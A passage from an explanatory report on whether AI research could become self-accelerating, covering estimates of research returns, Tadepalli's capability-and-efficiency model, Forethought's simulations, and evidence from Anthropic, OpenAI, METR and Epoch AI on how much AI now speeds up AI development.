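| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several fields, adjusted for fixed hardware | none given | 0.5 to 2 |
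| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | Image recognition, adjusted as above | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of these estimates share the same data.

### Why the estimates are fragile

The growth of research effort is the weakest figure in most of these calculations. Ho and Whitfill counted the authors who published in each field, but ideas move between fields. Transformers, for example, depend on residual connections, a technique that became popular in image recognition. An estimate for language models that leaves out researchers in other fields misses some of the effort behind the progress. As Chan and colleagues point out, this distorts r if the excluded fields grew at a different rate.

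The estimate of r depends heavily on which workforce is counted. According to Tadepalli's paper, OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the industry have grown by about 23% a year. If AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient every year, OpenAI's growth rate implies an r of about 1.1, and the industry's implies about 4.4. The right figure depends on how much of OpenAI's progress comes from ideas that other people had first, which nobody has measured.

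Compute for experiments creates a problem in the other direction, because its supply grew quickly over the period the data cover but would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion. If research depends on both labour and compute, and extra labour can make up for some of the missing compute, the returns to labour alone are r multiplied by labour's share of the research. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds. If labour therefore accounts for the remaining third of the research, and author counts reflect labour and compute together, their estimates fall from 1.26 to 0.42 and from 1.89 to 0.63. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter for this reason, partly because Davidson argues that near-frontier experiments have not become more common despite the growth in compute.

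Another problem is that most of the estimates measure the compute needed to train a model. The derivation depends on the compute needed to run one, because it assumes that better software lets a company run more AI researchers. More efficient training can produce a more capable model instead of more copies, and Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable to assume that the two are equally useful. That assumption may be too pessimistic if the researchers' talent matters more than their number.

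Economists developed the equation for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, but in an intelligence explosion, research effort might grow a thousandfold in a year or two. The equation implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, which is false because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The equation could therefore be badly wrong about very large workforces even if it fits the past well.

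None of these problems shows that r is below 1, but together they make the difference between 0.83 and 1.89 too small to support a confident conclusion either way.

### Capability and efficiency

The simple equation treats many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli's own model, published in October 2026, avoids this problem by dividing AI research into tasks and separating two ways that AI can improve.

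In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work on those tasks it can do with a given amount of compute. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one can't fully replace another. A company that writes code a thousand times faster still has to wait for people if only they can decide which experiments to run.

If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the tasks that only people can do eventually hold up everything else. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort can't exceed

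L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. If AI can do half of all tasks, unlimited efficiency makes research effort at most about 6 times as large as people could manage alone. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, AI can do more tasks but has to spread the same amount of computation across them. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and its chips can do the work of another 1,000. Its research effort can never exceed that of 2,000 people, however many tasks AI learns to do. Since ideas get harder to find, progress slows if the workforce stays the same size. Efficiency gains let the same chips do the work of more researchers, and an explosion cannot continue without them.

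A software intelligence explosion therefore requires two separate returns to exceed 1, and the smaller one determines whether growth accelerates in the long run. Tadepalli calculates the return for efficiency by dividing the yearly growth in AI's efficiency by the yearly growth in research staff, both in logarithms, which gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. At that return, each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

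Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks or knows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the share of tasks AI can do from the growth of METR's time horizons. Given the estimated distribution of task lengths, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the growth that came from larger training runs, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, which means that each doubling of total research raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research effort about 11-fold.

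### What the simulations show

Both central estimates exceed 1, but the ranges are wide. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different plausible values for the inputs:

| Result | Share of simulations |
| --- | --- |
| Both returns exceed 1 | 49% |
| Only capability returns exceed 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns exceed 1 | 7% |
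| Neither exceeds 1 | 7% |

The 49% figure is the share of simulations that produced an explosion, using input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion. Different ranges would give a different share, even if nothing about AI had changed.

The more robust finding is that efficiency is the likely bottleneck. Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

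The central figure of 1.07 depends heavily on how Tadepalli weights the four estimates of efficiency progress. Used alone, the estimate from the cost of running open models would give a return of about 1.36, while the estimate that counts only gains equally large at every scale would give about 0.1. The second figure is probably much too low as a forecast, because it leaves out the Transformer, and another invention of that kind could still bring a large gain on existing hardware. But it shows why giving a single estimate a sixth of the weight can move the result across the threshold.

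The estimated return to capability is well above 1, but it is uncertain. Only 15 of the tasks used to fit the distribution took people more than four hours. The return would have been about 1.4 if Tadepalli had included tasks longer than one hour, or if tasks could not substitute for one another at all. With both changes, it would have been roughly 0.5.

Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, perhaps the most serious obstacle to an explosion on fixed hardware. In the model, AI that chooses research directions better than any person would count only as an efficiency gain on that one task, which could make the model too pessimistic. The model also doesn't describe full automation, because some tasks always remain for people. If AI could do every task, human-only tasks would no longer be a limit, but the original question about efficiency would remain.

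With a return of 1.07, the explosion would also be very gradual. Each doubling of total research would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%. AI would have to become at least 15 orders of magnitude more efficient before this feedback alone made progress ten times as fast. Barely passing the threshold would therefore matter much less than the word "explosion" suggests.

Cunningham and colleagues use a different test that applies while people still do much of the research. They measure AI progress with a general capability index and estimate that each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to sustain itself. Even if AI had made researchers four times as productive over the last two years, which they consider very likely an overestimate, that would be only 9% per point. By the same arithmetic, reaching 15% would have taken a nine- or tenfold increase.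 The calculation is rough, but like Tadepalli's, it does not show that AI research is already far beyond the threshold.

### How far the acceleration could go

Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1, because there is a limit to how good the software on a given set of chips can be. Once software gets close to that limit, further research achieves nothing and r falls to zero. An explosion would begin to slow as soon as r dropped below 1, perhaps long before software reached the limit.

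Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first AI able to automate AI research will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude less efficient than the best possible software. They assume training it takes 10^28 FLOP, compared with about 10^24 for a human upbringing. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, they estimate that its training would have to become 2 to 6 orders of magnitude more efficient to match human learning.

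The other 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come from improvements on human learning. The brain has many connections relative to the amount of experience it receives, and on one reading of the research on language models, more training data could make its learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. AI researchers also spend much of their lives learning things that don't help with AI research. Carefully chosen teaching material might add a further factor of 3 to 300. These are guesses about what is possible, and Davidson and Houlden call them a massive source of uncertainty. The largest past gain in training efficiency they cite is only about two orders of magnitude, in the three years after GPT-2.

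They assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software quality and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after less than two orders of magnitude. Progress would then slow gradually, though it might remain much faster than it is today for a long time.

With a range of values for all these inputs, Forethought's simulations give about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in one year without new hardware, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. A year of progress means the amount that hardware and software together have recently produced in a year.

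Much of this result comes from the initial increase in AI labour rather than from the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. By their measure, software now doubles every three months, so at the median it would double every 11 days. Even if r were exactly 1 and progress never accelerated again, software would double 32 times in a year. That is as much as software now improves in eight years, or as much as hardware and software together improve in four.

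The simulations assume that extra labour can always make up for a lack of experiments to some degree. If it can't, a practical ceiling could apply long before the physical one. In Forethought's example with an elasticity of 0.83, the ceiling is about 30 times today's speed. If automation had already made progress 8 times as fast, the feedback loop could add less than another factor of 4 under that ceiling.

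Time is another practical limit. Ord focuses on what he calls the generation time, which is how long an improved AI takes to produce the next improvement. In the worked example with r = 1.2, the seventh doubling would take only three months, about as long as some current training runs. If every improvement needed a training run that long, later doublings could not come faster unless each run produced more than one doubling.

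Ord proves that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time between software generations shrinks towards zero. This makes a literal mathematical singularity less plausible, but growth could still be faster than exponential. If each generation squared the quality of the last, software quality would go from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million, but it would always be finite.

Companies could also shorten their training runs. If software made training 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. Davidson and Houlden added this option to their simulations and found almost no change in the chance of making three years of progress in one year. This is reassuring for people who expect an explosion only if training runs can keep getting shorter, but nobody has shown that they can.

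### What earlier discoveries do to the condition

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build the first AI researcher, but they don't lower the threshold that r must exceed. That threshold is 1 because the AI workforce doubles whenever the software does, however much people already know. If r is constant, it doesn't depend on A, so the same condition applies whether a world's algorithms are excellent or poor.

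If r falls as software improves, earlier discoveries make the condition harder to meet. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, r falls by 0.17 for every order of magnitude of software progress. Starting from 1.7, four orders of magnitude would bring r down to about 1. The same progress would cut the compute needed to build an AI researcher by a factor of 10,000. On these figures, if people made that progress before building the first AI researcher, r could be too low for an explosion by then.

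This follows from their model rather than from observation. They acknowledge that r could fall much sooner, or stay high until software is close to its limit. But the direction is plausible, and Forethought's earlier paper also concludes that the sooner AI can automate its own research, the more likely r is to still be above 1.

Some discoveries could raise r instead. A reliable way to predict the results of large experiments from small ones would let AI researchers achieve more without extra compute. A new kind of AI might also offer many easy improvements that nobody has looked for yet, as deep learning did. If AI became much better than people at choosing what to investigate, each unit of AI labour might produce more progress than the historical data suggest.

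The value of r would fall if useful experiments had to grow along with the largest models, or if further progress depended on data that AI can't generate for itself. AI can quickly check whether a change to a program makes it run faster, but Chan and colleagues note that fields such as biology may need slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. An AI could then keep improving at AI research while progressing more slowly in other fields.

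Governments and companies could also try to lower r. In Tadepalli's model, a limit on efficiency progress that kept its return at or below 1 would prevent an explosion, however quickly capability improved. At the central estimate, the return would have to fall by only about 6%, but if the true return were 2.5, at the top of the range, it would have to fall by 60%. A government would therefore need far better measurements to know whether a limit was strict enough.

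## What AI systems have contributed to AI research so far

Estimates of the returns to research rely mostly on work that people did. AI systems now do enough AI research that we can also look for direct signs of premise 4, the claim that an AI past the entry requirement would lower that requirement further. AI companies publish many figures on this, but most describe how much work their AI systems do. An AI can write nearly all of a company's code without making research much faster, and even faster research may not make the next AI any cheaper to build.

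### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic calculates the share by dividing the lines it can trace to Claude by all the lines that go into production. This probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and the total includes code that other programs generate automatically.

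By September, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which reports on the company's securities filing. Some of the increase may come from a different way of counting. Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more when the share traced to Claude was just over 80%, because they included scripts and experimental code.

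Coding is only part of research, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimates AI's share of all the company's research and development. Claude "led" 26% of that work in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

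Anthropic's own models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records, placing more than 90% of it at AL3 or above and none at AL5. Mint says Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, while Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, puts the share at 1% in March. Both figures can be true, and either way nearly all the growth in Claude's share took place within about six months.

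OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the running time of the company's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so this ratio doesn't mean that AI did three-quarters of the research. Agents did very little of the high-level planning and needed help with longer tasks. When they succeeded at something that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases.

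These shares are hard to convert into a speed-up. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took people no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with the rest.

It could also be smaller, because Claude does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have spent that much of an engineer's time on them, so they add much more to Claude's share of the work than to the company's progress.

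### How much faster AI makes researchers

The best way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to choose at random which tasks people may use it for. METR did this in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

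Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, so the slowdown is out of date. But they also misjudged their own speed, which still matters because many of the newer figures are self-reported.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they produced around 12 times as much, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came from informal Slack polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, partly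 for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

Code output is easier to count but even harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to the securities filing, the figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times. If code were a good measure of research, Anthropic's research would have become over five times as fast in a single quarter, and no other evidence suggests that it did. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

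Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if the other parts of a researcher's job were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only up to a limit. As a reader of his post notes, people who used to spend half their time on other work could then at most double their output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the new code isn't very useful, or that researchers can partly replace other work with code, for instance by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Another reader, who works on products, reports testing ideas more quickly and cheaply but finding good ones about as often as before.

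Even a correct figure for individual productivity would not show how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed to double the overall pace of progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interprets this as about a 40-fold acceleration of research labour, and guesses that a fivefold acceleration would be enough. If Redwood is right, a true fourfold gain would already have nearly doubled the pace of progress. The two estimates probably differ because Anthropic and Redwood disagree about how much research has to wait for experiments.

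Anthropic also comes close to testing premise 4. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The test shows that Claude has become much better at speeding up code, but Anthropic warns against assuming the same speed-up in real training. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with. Engineers have already spent years improving the code that trains the largest models, so an AI would have much less to improve.

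### What AI has discovered

AI has already slightly reduced the time it takes to train a leading model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made the operation 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

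Gemini models also wrote AlphaEvolve's proposals, so this is a case of an AI reducing the cost of its successors. But threefold software progress per year, a fairly typical estimate, would take about 110 improvements of that size.

AlphaEvolve's more famous discovery was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49. If a program applies the new method repeatedly to larger matrices with n rows, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.793 instead of n^2.807. The saving in Gemini's training did not come from this result. AI developers rarely use even the 1969 method, because it needs extra additions and their chips are built for ordinary matrix multiplication.

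The most impressive discoveries of 2026 are also theoretical. On October 6 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the Fourier transform, and multiply whole numbers, in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and n is the size of the input. Most experts had believed that n log n was the best possible for multiplication. In November OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are both sufficient and necessary to compute the Fourier transform in the standard linear-circuit model, according to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026).

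Formulas like these describe how the work grows as inputs become very large, and they leave out constant factors. Suppose the old method takes n log₂ n steps and the new one takes 10n√(log₂ n). For a million numbers, log₂ n is about 20, so the old method takes about 20 steps per number and the new one takes about 45. The new method is faster only when √(log₂ n) is more than 10, so n must exceed 2^100, or about 10^30, which is more numbers than any computer could store.

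The factor of 10 is made up. If it were 2, the new method would be more than twice as fast for a million numbers. Even then, it would do little to speed up current language models, which spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. The multiplication algorithm is for enormous whole numbers, while AI chips mostly work with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which are the sets of links that connect a network with the lowest total weight. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The problem had been open for decades, but there was almost nothing left to gain in practice, because a method Bernard Chazelle published in 2000 was already within a factor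 of about 4 of linear time for any network that could exist.

These results are better evidence of what AI can do than of AI becoming cheaper. A model that finds ideas specialists missed for decades has some of the ability AI research needs. However, a computer can easily check a proof, while a new training method is harder to test because it might work in a small model and fail in a large one.

In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude agents to work on an open question in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments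 themselves, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

### Whether AI is improving faster

If AI is speeding up AI research, recent models should be improving faster than earlier ones did. One way to check is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes on half of its attempts. METR measured task length by timing hired programmers instead of guessing how long people would take. In one example from Understanding AI, people took about eight hours to speed up a program for testing stock trades.

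| Model | Year | Approximate time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude Opus 3 | 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days counting only from 2023. These rates equal about 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth a year. The measure is becoming less useful for the best models because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. METR described Mythos Preview as at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

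Most of this acceleration started too early for AI to have caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and that time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Claude was then writing at most a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

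A second acceleration is harder to explain without AI. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

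The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, that would mean AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The result seems to have surprised METR too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading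 indicators in the private version.

The factor of 2 is uncertain, however. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. This may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that, according to METR, the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

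If the acceleration is real and training compute is growing no faster than before, the acceleration must come from better software. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software used to become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew 12-fold a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace means effective compute grows 12 × 12 = 144-fold a year. Compute still supplies a factor of 4, which leaves 36 for software. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the earlier pace, software would supply a factor of about 6.

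A factor of 36 looks too high, and some of the gain probably comes from training aimed at benchmark-style tasks. A factor of 6 is easier to believe. Either would mean that the compute needed to reach a given score is now falling faster than before, partly because of AI. That would be much stronger evidence for premise 4 than AlphaEvolve's 1%.

Direct measurements of efficiency could show whether this is true. METR had access to Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. This is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means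 the public has to rely on METR's judgement instead of the data.

### Work that is hard to check

Nearly all the evidence of rapid progress comes from tasks with a clear measure of success. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They expect the speed of AI's effects on the world to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities.

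Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In one partial exception, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

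On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference could be especially damaging in a feedback loop. If an AI can't tell when someone else's idea is better than its own, a company that lets it choose which ideas to pursue will waste experiments on worse ones.

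Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

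The comparison favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is therefore more informative than the 64% figure.

Anthropic argues that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. It says that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is already good at this. The history of language models partly supports this view, since many small improvements have followed the Transformer. But someone still has to decide which improvements are worth testing on expensive chips, and Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

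AI research may still be easier to automate than Epoch AI's work. Chan and colleagues point out that it happens mostly on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the kind of work AI companies have the most data and expertise on. They extrapolate recent trends and tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months. OpenAI says that it already has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

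Chan and colleagues judged that automation still falls short of an intelligence explosion, using a calculation from July 2026, before METR's assessment. METR's result probably means an explosion is closer, but a single doubling in pace does not show that progress has become self-sustaining.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But METR had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident that it had found them all.
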